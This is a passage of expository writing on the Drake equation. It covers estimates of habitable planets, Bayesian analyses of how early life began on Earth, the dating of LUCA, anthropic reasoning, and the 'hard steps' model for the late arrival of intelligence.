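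This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these studies extrapolate from Kepler data. Bryson and colleagues warn that the error bars usually leave out the bias from extrapolating the wrong curve. A range of 0.05 to 1 seems a fair summary, with 0.1 to 0.2 most likely. New telescopes should narrow this range, but not quickly, because Europe's PLATO is predicted to find about a dozen small habitable-zone planets around Sun-like stars, and China's Earth 2.0 is predicted to find 10 to 20.

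### Which stars count

About a tenth of stars are like the Sun, and three quarters are red dwarfs. Red dwarfs are so dim that their habitable zones lie very close to them, and planets there probably keep one side permanently facing the star. Astronomers do not know whether such planets can support life.

The number of Earth-sized planets in the habitable zones of red dwarfs is also uncertain. *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (2026), a study of the smaller red dwarfs using TESS, Kepler's successor, reports finding none. The survey could easily have missed them, so the result only sets an upper limit of 0.35 such planets per star.

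Wandel (2016), in *How far are Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence after Kepler?*, showed that the estimated number of habitable planets depends heavily on which stars are counted. He assumed that ten stars form in the Galaxy each year. If only single, Sun-like stars count and 2 per cent of them have a suitable planet, 0.004 habitable planets form a year. If red dwarfs also count and 40 per cent of stars have a suitable planet, the rate is about 4 a year, or 1,000 times higher. The distance to the nearest planet with life changes much less, because it depends on the cube root of the number of such planets. If life starts on a tenth of habitable planets, the nearest is about 140 light-years away at the lower rate and 14 at the higher.

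The value of R∗, the star formation rate, depends on the period considered. The Galaxy has perhaps 100 to 300 billion stars and is about ten billion years old, so on average it has formed 10 to 30 stars a year. Frank and Sullivan used 50 in 2013. Today's rate is lower than the average, probably about five. But if intelligence takes four or five billion years to evolve, the civilisations arising now come from stars that formed that long ago, so R∗ should be the rate at that time.

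If the Galaxy forms ten stars a year, a tenth of them Sun-like, and eta-Earth is 0.1 to 0.6, it forms 0.1 to 0.6 habitable planets a year. Prantzos's figure of 0.1 is at the bottom of that range.

### Asking more of a planet

If a fifth of all stars have a rocky planet in the habitable zone, the Galaxy has 20 to 60 billion of them. Manuel Scherf, Helmut Lammer and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 250,000 of these could keep the kind of atmosphere complex life on Earth needs, dominated by nitrogen and oxygen with little carbon dioxide.

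The requirement rules out planets in two main ways. Near the outer edge of the habitable zone, a planet stays warm only if its atmosphere holds so much carbon dioxide that it would poison animals. Many stars, especially red dwarfs, also give off strong ultraviolet and X-ray radiation for a long time, which heats a planet's upper atmosphere until the nitrogen escapes into space.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, give that count error bars of plus 7.16 million and minus 240,000, a range of 10,000 to 7.4 million. They say the upper bar reflects uncertainty in the assumptions and is not a measurement. Scherf and colleagues regard their figure as a maximum because they left out requirements that nobody can yet quantify, such as the origin of life.

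Some of the requirements that Scherf and colleagues apply belong in f_i, not n_e. Microbes lived on Earth for well over a billion years with almost no oxygen in the air, so the excluded planets might still have life. Anyone who puts 250,000 planets into the Drake equation should use a higher f_i than someone who starts with 60 billion, or they will count the same obstacle twice.

Survival matters more when there are fewer habitable planets. Suppose each of the 250,000 produces exactly one civilisation, at a random moment in five billion years. A civilisation then appears about every 20,000 years, so the average lifetime must be about 20,000 years for an average of one to exist at a time. The required lifetime is about 700 years with 7.4 million planets and 500,000 years with 10,000. Rahvar and Rouhani do the same calculation with a million planets and get 5,000 years, which they use to set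 a limit on how long civilisations last.

Scherf and Lammer presented a stricter version at a conference in Helsinki in 2025. They also required enough oxygen for open fires, which a species needs to smelt metal, and a biosphere that lasts long enough for intelligence to evolve. By their estimate, civilisations must last at least 280,000 years on average for one other to exist at the same time as ours.

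### Civilisations on schedule

Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice took the opposite approach in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life* (2020). They assumed that what happened on Earth happens on every similar planet. In their strictest case, a habitable-zone planet around a star as rich in heavy elements as the Sun always produces a civilisation when it is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old. They concluded that the Galaxy now has 36 communicating civilisations, with a range of 4 to 211.

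They got 36 by assuming that a civilisation communicates for 100 years, roughly as long as humans have had radio, and multiplying that by a birth rate of 0.36 civilisations a year. A lifetime of 1,000 years would give 360, and 10,000 years would give 3,600. The birth rate comes from setting f_l, f_i and f_c to 1 on every planet that qualifies, as the scientists at Green Bank nearly did. They therefore improved the count of planets but made much the same guess about what happens on them.

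### Whether anyone else ever arose

In 2016 Frank and Sullivan asked whether another technological species, living or extinct, has ever existed in the observable universe, a question that again does not involve L. They concluded that humans are probably the only such species ever to have existed there if the chance that a given habitable planet ever produces one is below about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, derive the threshold from an estimate of 2 × 10²² stars in the observable universe. If a fifth of these have a habitable planet, there are 4 × 10²¹ such planets. Multiplying by the threshold probability of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ per planet gives an expected 0.01 technological species, so the history of the universe would have to be rerun about 100 times to get one. Baak and Snoek argue that the existence of humans statistically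 rules out lower probabilities, but this depends on how one treats the observer selection effect.

A chance just above the threshold does not make other technological species likely, since at ten times the threshold their expected number is still only 0.1. Their existence becomes more likely than not once that number passes 0.69, which requires a chance of about 1.7 × 10⁻²², or 70 times the threshold. The Milky Way figure of one in 60 billion uses a looser standard, an expected number of 1 instead of 0.01.

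Stricter requirements for planets would also raise the threshold for the universe, to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ if only 250,000 planets per galaxy qualify instead of 60 billion. That is still minute, but nobody has a lower limit on f_l that would put the true value above it. People who conclude from the threshold's size that other civilisations must have existed, as some do, are therefore assuming a value for f_l that hasn't been established.

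### How far the counts narrow the answer

In 1961 R∗ was the only term based on any measurement. Astronomers now know that most stars have planets, so f_p is close to 1, and they know R∗ to within a factor of about ten. For Sun-like stars, they know the number of rocky planets in the habitable zone to within a factor of about 20. They don't yet know what fraction of those planets is actually habitable, or whether to count planets around red dwarfs.

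These counts put a ceiling of a few per year on Γ, but no floor, because f_l, f_i and f_c could all be tiny.

These counts also convert the range of Γ in which survival matters, about one per century to one per ten billion years, into a fraction of planets. If the Galaxy forms 0.1 habitable planets a year, survival matters when between one in ten and one in a billion of them produce a civilisation. Counting red dwarfs lowers both limits by a factor of up to 40. A better estimate of eta-Earth can move these limits a little, but it cannot show where the true fraction lies relative to them.

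### Measuring f_l with the Habitable Worlds Observatory

Astronomers could also come to estimate the next term, f_l, by counting. NASA is planning a space telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, that would block out the light of nearby stars to examine the light their rocky planets reflect. Astronomers would look for gases that life produces, such as oxygen together with methane, which react with each other and disappear unless something keeps replacing them.

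If a fraction f of planets have detectable life, the chance that n planets in a row show none is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one, astronomers need enough planets to bring this below 5 per cent:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

If f is 10 per cent, n is 29. Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO): Living Worlds Working Group*, but quote a target of about 25 planets from an earlier national survey of astronomy. The formula gives 93 per cent confidence for 25 planets.

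A telescope could miss life on some inhabited planets. Arney and colleagues assume that each suitable planet resembles Earth at a random moment in its history. For the first 11 per cent of that history, Earth may have had no life to detect. For another 44 per cent, its air held so little oxygen that the only detectable sign of life might have been ozone, which shows up in ultraviolet light. A telescope that cannot observe in ultraviolet would therefore detect life during only 44 per cent of Earth's history, and one that can would detect it during 88 per cent. The table shows how many planets each kind of telescope must examine to test a given hypothesis at 95 per cent confidence.

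| Share of rocky habitable-zone planets that resemble Earth at some stage | Share of Earth's history in which the telescope would recognise life | Planets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 5 |
| 50% | 44% | 12 |
| 25% | 44% | 26 |
| 10% | 88% | 33 |
| 5% | 88% | 67 |

Finding 33 planets requires at least 330 suitable stars if eta-Earth is 0.1, but 55 if it is 0.6.

Finding life would be much stronger evidence than finding none. According to *Testing Origin-of-Life Theories with the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025), a single living planet would refute the view that the origin of life is a vanishingly unlikely accident. The selection effect that makes Earth uninformative would not apply, because humans would exist whether or not that planet had life. If f_l were one in a trillion, the chance of finding life on any of 33 planets would be about one in 30 billion. Confirming a detection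 would be difficult, because oxygen can also form without life when starlight breaks up water vapour.

We would learn much less from finding nothing. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, studied this case for surveys of up to 100 planets and concluded that the planned telescopes would examine enough planets to set a meaningful upper limit on the fraction with detectable life. By the formula above, finding none on 100 planets would put that fraction below about 3 per cent. That would rule out Drake's value of 1 for f_l, at least for life that astronomers can recognise from a distance. But it would barely help distinguish an f_l of one in 1,000 from one in a trillion, because a survey of 100 planets would probably find nothing in either case.

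## The early start of life on Earth as evidence

The date when life appeared on Earth is a clue to f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, in addition to the fact that life appeared here at all. Zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water 4.404 billion years ago, about 140 million years after the planet formed. The oldest undisputed fossils are microbes in Australian rocks 3.465 billion years old, and disputed evidence points to life several hundred million years earlier. Plants should survive for roughly another 0.9 billion years, until the brightening Sun leaves them too little carbon dioxide. Earth's habitable window is therefore about 5.3 billion years long, and life appeared in the first fifth of it.

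Many people have concluded that life begins easily. Commenting on 3.7-billion-year-old fossils from Greenland, Abigail Allwood wrote in *Nature* that life is not "a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing". If life typically took a trillion years to begin, it would be odd for it to have appeared on Earth almost as soon as it could.

The physicist Brandon Carter raised the standard objection in 1983. On Earth, evolution took about four billion years to get from the first microbes to intelligent observers. If evolution usually takes that long, most observers will find that life began early on their planet, because few planets where it began late will have produced observers yet.

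Suppose that evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to produce observers. Earth has 0.9 billion habitable years left, so life had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago. Observers on a planet like Earth would then find that life began between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago, whether it begins on every such planet or on one in a trillion. A date of 3.7 billion years ago, near the middle of that range, would not be surprising. The date is evidence only to the extent that life began earlier than it had to.

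### A constant rate of origin

Spiegel and Turner (2011) turned this into a calculation in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They assumed that life begins on a suitable planet at a constant rate, λ, much as radioactive atoms decay. The chance that it has begun by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt).

Two lengths of time matter, both measured from when Earth first became suitable. Life had demonstrably begun by t₁, and t₂ is the latest it could have begun and still left time for observers to evolve by now. Only planets where life began before t₂ have observers, so the probability that observers find a start as early as Earth's is:

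(1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

If λ is very large, this is about 1. If λ is tiny, life was equally likely to begin at any moment before t₂, so the probability is t₁/t₂. The Bayes factor in favour of a high rate is therefore about t₂/t₁, whether the low rate is one origin per trillion years or one per trillion trillion years. So an early start can be evidence against low rates as a group, but it doesn't help us tell one very low rate from another.

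Spiegel and Turner tried several sets of dates, in billions of years:

| Case | t₁ | t₂ | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life began almost at once | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

They did not consider a factor below about ten a strong reason to prefer either hypothesis, and they had no direct evidence for the first case. The conservative case applies if evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years to produce observers, or if life can begin only on a young planet. Under either condition, life on Earth had to begin about when it did, so the date is almost worthless as evidence.

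They then combined the optimistic case with three priors. One gave equal weight to every rate up to 1,000 per billion years, which favours high rates. Another gave equal weight to every average waiting time, which favours low rates. The evidence hardly changed either distribution.

The third prior, which Spiegel and Turner thought the most appropriate, was log-uniform, giving equal weight to each factor of ten. The evidence shifted it towards high rates but still left a 12 per cent chance that life takes more than a billion years on average to begin. That figure depends on the lowest rate allowed, which was one origin per trillion years. If the range extends down to a rate at which life begins about once per galaxy, the same formula gives roughly 25 per cent, and if it extends to about once per observable universe, nearly 40 per cent.

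Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier used the same early date to argue that life is common. Spiegel and Turner showed that this conclusion came mostly from an implicit prior that made very low rates improbable before anyone looked at the evidence.

### Comparing fast with slow

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the time that intelligence needs to evolve as a second unknown with its own constant rate, whereas Spiegel and Turner had fixed it at a few assumed values. He also compared two extreme hypotheses instead of estimating the rate at which life begins. In one, life typically begins much sooner than the date of its first trace, and in the other it typically takes much longer. Each extreme gives a definite prediction, so the comparison needs no prior over the rates in between.

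The odds in favour of fast abiogenesis are:

T / (2t)

T is the length of the habitable window, in which both life and intelligence must appear, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first trace of life.

The formula can be derived geometrically. If life and intelligence are both slow to appear, every pair of waiting times that fits into the window is equally likely. On a graph with one wait along each axis, these pairs fill a triangle with two sides of length T and an area of T²/2. Earth's history corresponds to a small square inside the triangle. Life began in the first t years, and because that date is uncertain by t, so is the time that intelligence took afterwards. The square has an area of t², so the probability of Earth's history is t² divided by T²/2, or 2t²/T².

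If life begins almost immediately and only intelligence is slow, the wait for intelligence must fall within a stretch of length t out of a possible T, which has probability t/T. Dividing t/T by 2t²/T² gives T/(2t).

If intelligence did not have to follow, the odds would be T/t, because a slow process has a t/T chance of happening in the first t years. Carter's selection effect therefore only halves the strength of the evidence in this model.

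The window, T, is 4.404 billion years so far plus 0.9 billion to come, or 5.304 billion. The Greenland fossils give a t of 0.7 billion years, so T / 2t is 3.8. Kipping (2025) applied the formula in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* to a new estimate that LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of all known life, lived 4.2 billion years ago. That makes t 0.204 billion years and T / 2t 13.

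| Earliest sign of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil microbial mounds, Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon, possibly from living things | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians conventionally call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence, so Kipping presents the LUCA date as the first to exceed that threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, though, and someone who already accepted the carbon in the zircon as a sign of life would learn only a little more from the LUCA date.

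Kipping describes the odds as a minimum because the formula assumes that intelligence usually evolves very slowly, which is the case least favourable to fast abiogenesis. If intelligence usually evolves sooner, observers could also arise on planets where life began late. Slow abiogenesis would then often lead to a late start, so Earth's early start would be stronger evidence against it. Life must also have begun before it left its first trace, so an older trace would raise the odds further.

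Changing the other dates has little effect on the result. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9, the odds rise to 15 to 1. The least favourable length for the window is 4.6 billion years, which gives 11 to 1. Kipping also considered the possibility of an unknown civilisation 350 million years ago, which would mean intelligence took less time to evolve, and still got at least 10 to 1. If life began on Mars, which may have had oceans 4.5 billion years ago, and then travelled to Earth, the odds are 9 to 1.

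### What the odds apply to

Kipping's method removes the need for a prior over abiogenesis rates, but its conclusion still depends on the prior probability that abiogenesis is fast. Someone who starts at even odds ends up 93 per cent confident that it is fast, while someone who starts at 1 per cent ends up at 12 per cent. Slow abiogenesis also includes the possibility that f_l is one in a trillion, in which case the Galaxy would probably hold no other civilisations, however long they lasted. Odds of 13 to 1 in favour of fast abiogenesis make that possibility less likely, but not negligible.

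The odds also concern only planets like the early Earth. Kipping asks what would happen if Earth's history ran again from the first oceans, and he accepts that such conditions could be extremely rare. Life might then be almost certain on a planet like Earth and still be rare in the Galaxy. In the Drake equation, n_e would be small instead of f_l, but Γ, the birth rate of civilisations, would be just as small. Spiegel and Turner note that if the rate of abiogenesis varies between planets, observers will tend to arise where it is high, so Earth's rate probably exceeds the average.

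The formula also assumes that life could have begun at any time in the window. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) gives this some support, since in its climate model oceans, plate tectonics and the weathering of rock keep a lifeless Earth habitable for billions of years. But a habitable planet may lack the conditions life needs to start. If the necessary chemistry was available only for the first 500 million years after the oceans formed, life had to begin then or not at all, and the odds for fast abiogenesis fall to about 0.5 / 0.204, or 2.5 to 1. Kipping replies that life itself caused much of the later change in Earth's environment, so that change would not have happened on a lifeless planet.

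*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) concludes that Kipping's analysis narrows the uncertainty without removing it. That seems right, because the early start favours easy abiogenesis by a factor of only about 3 to 13, while the plausible range of f_l covers many factors of ten.

### How good is the date for LUCA?

The odds of 13 to 1 depend on a molecular clock study by Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*. A molecular clock measures how much the same gene differs between species and converts the differences into years using fossils and chemical traces of known age.

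LUCA is hard to date because it is at the root of the family tree, with no older branch to show how fast genes were changing, so the team chose five pairs of genes that had arisen by duplication before LUCA lived. Both copies passed through every later split between lineages, so each split appears twice in the gene's family tree and must have the same date both times. The team could therefore use many of its 13 dated reference points twice.

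The team estimated that LUCA lived 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago. By Kipping's formula, the younger limit gives odds of 8 to 1 and the older one 36 to 1. The range covering all the team's analyses is broader, from 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago, and its younger limit gives odds of 6 to 1. The odds exceed 10 to 1 only if LUCA lived more than about 4.14 billion years ago.

Moody and colleagues set the upper limit on LUCA's age at about 4.51 billion years, the date of the impact that formed the Moon, because that impact would have sterilised the planet. Some earlier studies had set a much younger limit, on the theory that an asteroid bombardment 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago would have killed all life. Moody and colleagues rejected that limit because the evidence for the bombardment comes from the Moon's craters, and researchers dispute how intense it was and even whether it happened.

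LUCA was not the first living thing. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and an early immune system against viruses, and that it lived among other microbes. In *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, a commentary on the study, Goldman and Becerra (2024) note that the study's date for LUCA leaves only 100 to 200 million years for life to begin and become so complex. They praise the study's rigour but call dating LUCA a complex and uncertain problem. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) also treats LUCA's great age and complexity together as perplexing. Either early evolution was remarkably fast or the date is too old.

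In *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, Jordan Douglas and co-authors give a reason to suspect that such dates are too old. Modern proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid, but early life probably used fewer. Proteins would have changed rapidly each time life adopted a new one. Standard clocks are built for a constant set of 20, so they count these bursts of change as extra time. In simulations where one amino acid arrived late, a standard clock overestimated the age of the tree by 21 per cent on average.

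Douglas and colleagues then examined a family of ancient enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them. They argue that if these enzymes had evolved at a steady pace, life would be at least three billion years older than Earth. Their correction helped only a little. Of the seven versions they tried, four moved the estimated age 0.3 to 3.7 per cent closer to Earth's age, and two moved it further away. They were dating the root of the enzyme family, which is older than LUCA, and they took LUCA's date from Moody's team. Their results show that molecular clocks can be badly wrong near the origin of life, but not how wrong the LUCA date might be.

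*DPANN Archaea and CPR Bacteria*, which uses the same paired-gene method, acknowledges that molecular clocks are limited by a shortage of microbial fossils and by rates of change that vary over time. Another clock study, *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, assumes that LUCA could have lived at any time from 4.4 to 3.5 billion years ago.

Molecular clocks and geological evidence also give different dates for later events. Westall's *What the earliest evidence for life tells us* (2025) reports that some clocks date oxygen-producing photosynthesis to 3.5 to 3.2 billion years ago, while most of the geological evidence points to 3.2 to 2.8 billion. Relying only on the fossils gives odds of about 3 or 4 to 1.

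### Is our existence itself evidence?

The argument so far assumes that observers exist and concerns only when life began. A separate dispute is whether life's existence on Earth is itself evidence that life begins easily. Carter, Kipping and Lewis thought it was not, because of the selection effect.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, replies that Carter mishandles what philosophers call old evidence, meaning facts already known before anyone tests a hypothesis against them. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in a row. This result favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by 8 to 1, because before the tosses the probability of three heads was 1 for a two-headed coin and one in eight for a fair coin. It would be wrong to say that the tosses reveal nothing about the coin because they are over and the probability of three heads is now 1. Whitmire argues that we should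 likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

Whitmire notes that the time life takes to begin depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Two unrelated timescales are rarely similar. Of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes, for example, only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of one year. Life should therefore begin either much faster than planets become uninhabitable or much more slowly. Whitmire takes the probability of life on Earth as about 1 if life begins quickly and less than 0.1 if it begins slowly. The Bayes factor is then more than 10, so someone who starts at even odds should be at least 91 per cent confident that life begins easily.

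The figure of a tenth is an assumption. If "slow" meant one planet in a trillion, the same reasoning would favour easy abiogenesis by a trillion to one, which would outweigh almost anyone's prior. Whitmire's argument is therefore either mistaken or close to decisive. He agrees that the early date is not evidence by itself, because of the selection effect, and his argument does not rely on it. Baak and Snoek accept his reasoning and use it to set a lower limit on the number of civilisations.

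The coin example leaves out the selection effect, because the person tossing the coin would also have been there to see tails. To include it, imagine a billion people asleep in separate rooms. In each room a machine tosses a coin three times and wakes the sleeper only if all three tosses land heads. The coins are either all fair, in which case about 125 million people wake, or all two-headed, in which case all billion do. Either way, everyone who wakes finds that their coin landed heads three times. The dispute is over whether waking up is evidence for two-headed coins because they would wake eight times as many people.

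According to what philosophers call the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains credit in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, and Whitmire's conclusion follows. On the opposing view, all that matters is that somebody wakes up, which is practically certain with either kind of coin.

Whitmire also compares the origin of life to a person's own conception. Using contraception cuts a couple's chance of conceiving in a year from 85 per cent to 1 per cent, so someone who starts at even odds should be 99 per cent sure that their parents did not use it. This inference is sound because both kinds of couple live in the same world and most children come from couples who did not use contraception. In Whitmire's argument about life, however, abiogenesis is either easy on all Earth-like planets or hard on all of them. His second version of the comparison, about whether conception is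 easy in general, depends on the same disputed step as his argument about life.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work through the mathematics with an observer called Alice. Part of her evidence is that someone with exactly her memories exists. This is more probable if there are more observers, because each one has a tiny chance of being Alice. If she used only this part, she could go from a log-uniform prior to 99.9 per cent confidence that life begins on more than one suitable planet in 1,000, even if she were in a prison cell and knew nothing about other planets. Brewer and colleagues consider that conclusion inappropriate.

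They therefore add a second part: out of all the observers who exist, Alice is the one doing the reasoning. If there are M observers, the probability of that is 1/M, which cancels the advantage of a larger population. What remains is the probability that there are any observers at all:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of suitable planets and p is the chance that each produces observers. Alice's existence is then evidence only against values of p well below 1/N, for which the universe would probably have no observers.

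Brewer and colleagues do not discuss Whitmire, but their formula implies that he would be right if Earth were the only suitable planet. N would then be 1, and the existence of observers would strongly favour easy abiogenesis. With billions of trillions of planets in the observable universe, the existence of observers rules out almost no rate of abiogenesis. They also conclude that the early start of life on Earth leaves pessimistic rates possible.

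Assuming a selection effect is safer, although the philosophical question is unsettled. People who accept the self-indication assumption can accept what Alice concludes in her cell, but they would then be deciding that life is common without examining any other planet, relying mostly on a contested principle of reasoning.

### What existence alone can establish

Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, calculated how much can be learned about f_l from the fact that life began on at least one planet in the Galaxy, with no other evidence. The probability of this evidence is 1 − (1 − f_l)^N, as in Alice's case, but N is now the number of habitable planets in the Galaxy. They used three priors: an optimistic one with equal weight on every value of f_l, an agnostic, log-uniform one, and a pessimistic one that puts much more weight on tiny values. All three allowed f_l to be as low as one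 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). The table shows the value that f_l exceeds with 95 per cent probability.

| Habitable planets in the Galaxy | Optimist | Agnostic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the evidence | 4.9% | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 11% | 1.5% | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 0.0055% | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 million | 4.9% | 0.00001% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The optimist and the pessimist barely change their minds. The agnostic learns a good deal, but the limit falls as the number of habitable planets rises, because with more planets even a very unlikely event will probably happen somewhere. If the Galaxy has 40 billion rocky planets in habitable zones, all of them suitable for life, the same calculation gives the agnostic a limit of about one in 20 billion. At that limit, we would expect about two planets with life in the Galaxy, only one more than we already know of.

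In this calculation, a large number of planets makes a low f_l easier to reconcile with our existence, although people often argue that life must be common because the Galaxy has so many planets. If habitable planets are extremely rare, life probably begins readily on the few that exist. The agnostic's limit also depends on Balbi and Lingam's choice to count only the Galaxy's habitable planets. Humans could have arisen in any galaxy, and counting the habitable planets in all of them would lower the limit much further.

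### A second, independent origin

Finding life that began separately from our own would be far more informative than any refinement of the dates. Spiegel and Turner considered the case in which life also arose on Mars within 500 million years of conditions there becoming suitable. If the same rate, λ per billion years, applies to both planets, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−0.5λ). At a rate of one origin per trillion years, that probability is 0.0005, so the discovery would favour fast abiogenesis over that rate by about 2,000 to 1. This ratio would grow without limit for lower rates, whereas the early start on Earth is equally strong evidence against every low rate.

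The difference arises because the selection effect does not apply to life on other planets. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, found that detecting life on even one nearby planet around another star would substantially change a pessimist's view of how common life is.

The second origin would have to be independent. Meteorites might have carried microbes between Mars and Earth, so life on both planets might have begun only once. Biologists could look for signs of shared ancestry, such as the genetic code and set of amino acids common to all known life. Contamination between star systems is much less plausible. Kipping estimates that an object from another star system strikes Earth only about once every 200 million years, so practically every such object would have to carry life for one to have seeded Earth in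 time for LUCA.

A second origin could also turn up on Earth, as microbes unrelated to all other life. Finding none is weaker evidence that life rarely starts, because, as Spiegel and Turner point out, once life exists on a planet, it may change the chance of life starting there again.

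## The late arrival of intelligence as evidence

Life appeared in the first fifth of Earth's habitable window, but a species that could build radio telescopes appeared only after 70 to 83 per cent of the window had passed, depending on how long plants will survive. This timing is the main evidence about f_i, the fraction of living planets where intelligence evolves. DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, calls f_i the least constrained of the biological terms in the Drake equation, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure intelligence.

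### Carter's coincidence

*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) compares the roughly four billion years that evolution took to produce a scientific civilisation with the roughly ten billion years for which the Sun will burn steadily in all. The Sun's lifetime is only about two and a half times as long, even though the two times have unrelated causes, since evolution is slow because living things are complicated and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

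Carter asked how long intelligence typically takes to evolve on a planet like Earth, and considered three answers:

- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** Humans should then have appeared when the Sun was young, and he could think of nothing that would have held them up.
- **About as long as the Sun's lifetime.** Two unrelated processes would then happen to take the same time, which is unlikely in advance.
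- **Much longer than the Sun's lifetime.** Most planets then never produce intelligence. On the few that do, it must appear before the star gives out, but there is no reason for it to appear long before.

Only the last answer explains the date without relying on coincidence. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably extremely rare, even if planets as favourable as Earth are common.

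### Counting the hard steps

Evolution had to pass through many steps to produce humans, and most of them may have been easy. The evolution of eyes is an example, because even a crude light detector is useful to almost any animal. A hard step is one that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable.

Suppose each step happens at a constant rate λ per year, as Spiegel and Turner assumed for the origin of life. A hard step then has a chance of about λT of happening within T years. If n hard steps must all happen, their chances multiply, so each one contributes a factor of T. The steps must also come in the right order, and only one of the n! possible orders is right. The chance that a planet completes them all is therefore about:

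(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ) × Tⁿ / n!

If five steps typically need 100 billion years each and a planet stays habitable for five billion, each λT is 0.05, and the formula gives a chance of about one in 400 million that all five happen in time. If the planet stayed habitable for twice as long, the chance would be 32 times higher.

On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Each step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, so their dates are like n random points on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after intelligence appears.

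This result doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. On successful planets, a step that typically takes a trillion years happens just as soon, on average, as one that typically takes 100 billion. People can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from dates, but they can't use the dates to estimate how hard the steps were, which is what f_i mostly depends on.

### How long Earth has left

Counting the steps requires an estimate of when the window will close. This will happen long before the Sun dies. The Sun brightens as it ages, and in a warmer climate rain dissolves rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting calculated that in 0.9 billion years carbon dioxide would fall to 10 parts per million, which they took to be the least that any land plant could live on. Most astrobiologists have used their estimate since.

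Two recent studies roughly double the estimated time that land plants have left. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, cite recent data suggesting that the weathering of rock depends only weakly on temperature. If so, carbon dioxide falls slowly, and plants will die of heat before they run out of it. They also think plants can stand more heat than earlier studies assumed. One grass survives repeated exposure to 65°C in hot volcanic soil with the help of a virus-infected fungus. They conclude that land plants could last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, and that evolution may therefore have needed fewer hard steps.

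*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less under a brighter Sun than the simple models behind the older estimates. In one extreme case, weathering keeps the temperature steady and carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million in 1.35 billion years, though plants that take in carbon dioxide at night, as cacti do, might survive for 1.84 billion years. In the other, carbon dioxide stays constant and the climate becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion.

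Each value of n in the table comes from setting the time left equal to T/(n + 1). Except in the first row, T is the 4.4 billion years since the first oceans plus the time left. The last column gives the largest number of hard steps for which at least 1 in 20 successful planets would have that much time left.

| Assumption about the end of the window | Billions of years left | T | Best estimate of n | Largest plausible n |
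|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole steady life (Carter, 1983) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Plants starve at 10 parts per million (1992 estimate) | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 16 |
| The same limit in the 2026 climate model | 1.35 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Most land plants overheat | 1.68 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 9 |
| All land plants overheat | 1.87 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 8 |

The best estimate of n is therefore between two and three if the newer studies are right, and about five otherwise. Neither figure is precise, because a single gap between random points is weak evidence of how many points there are. With only one hard step, 17 per cent of successful planets would have 0.9 billion years or less remaining, so even the shortest estimate of the remaining time is compatible with n = 1.

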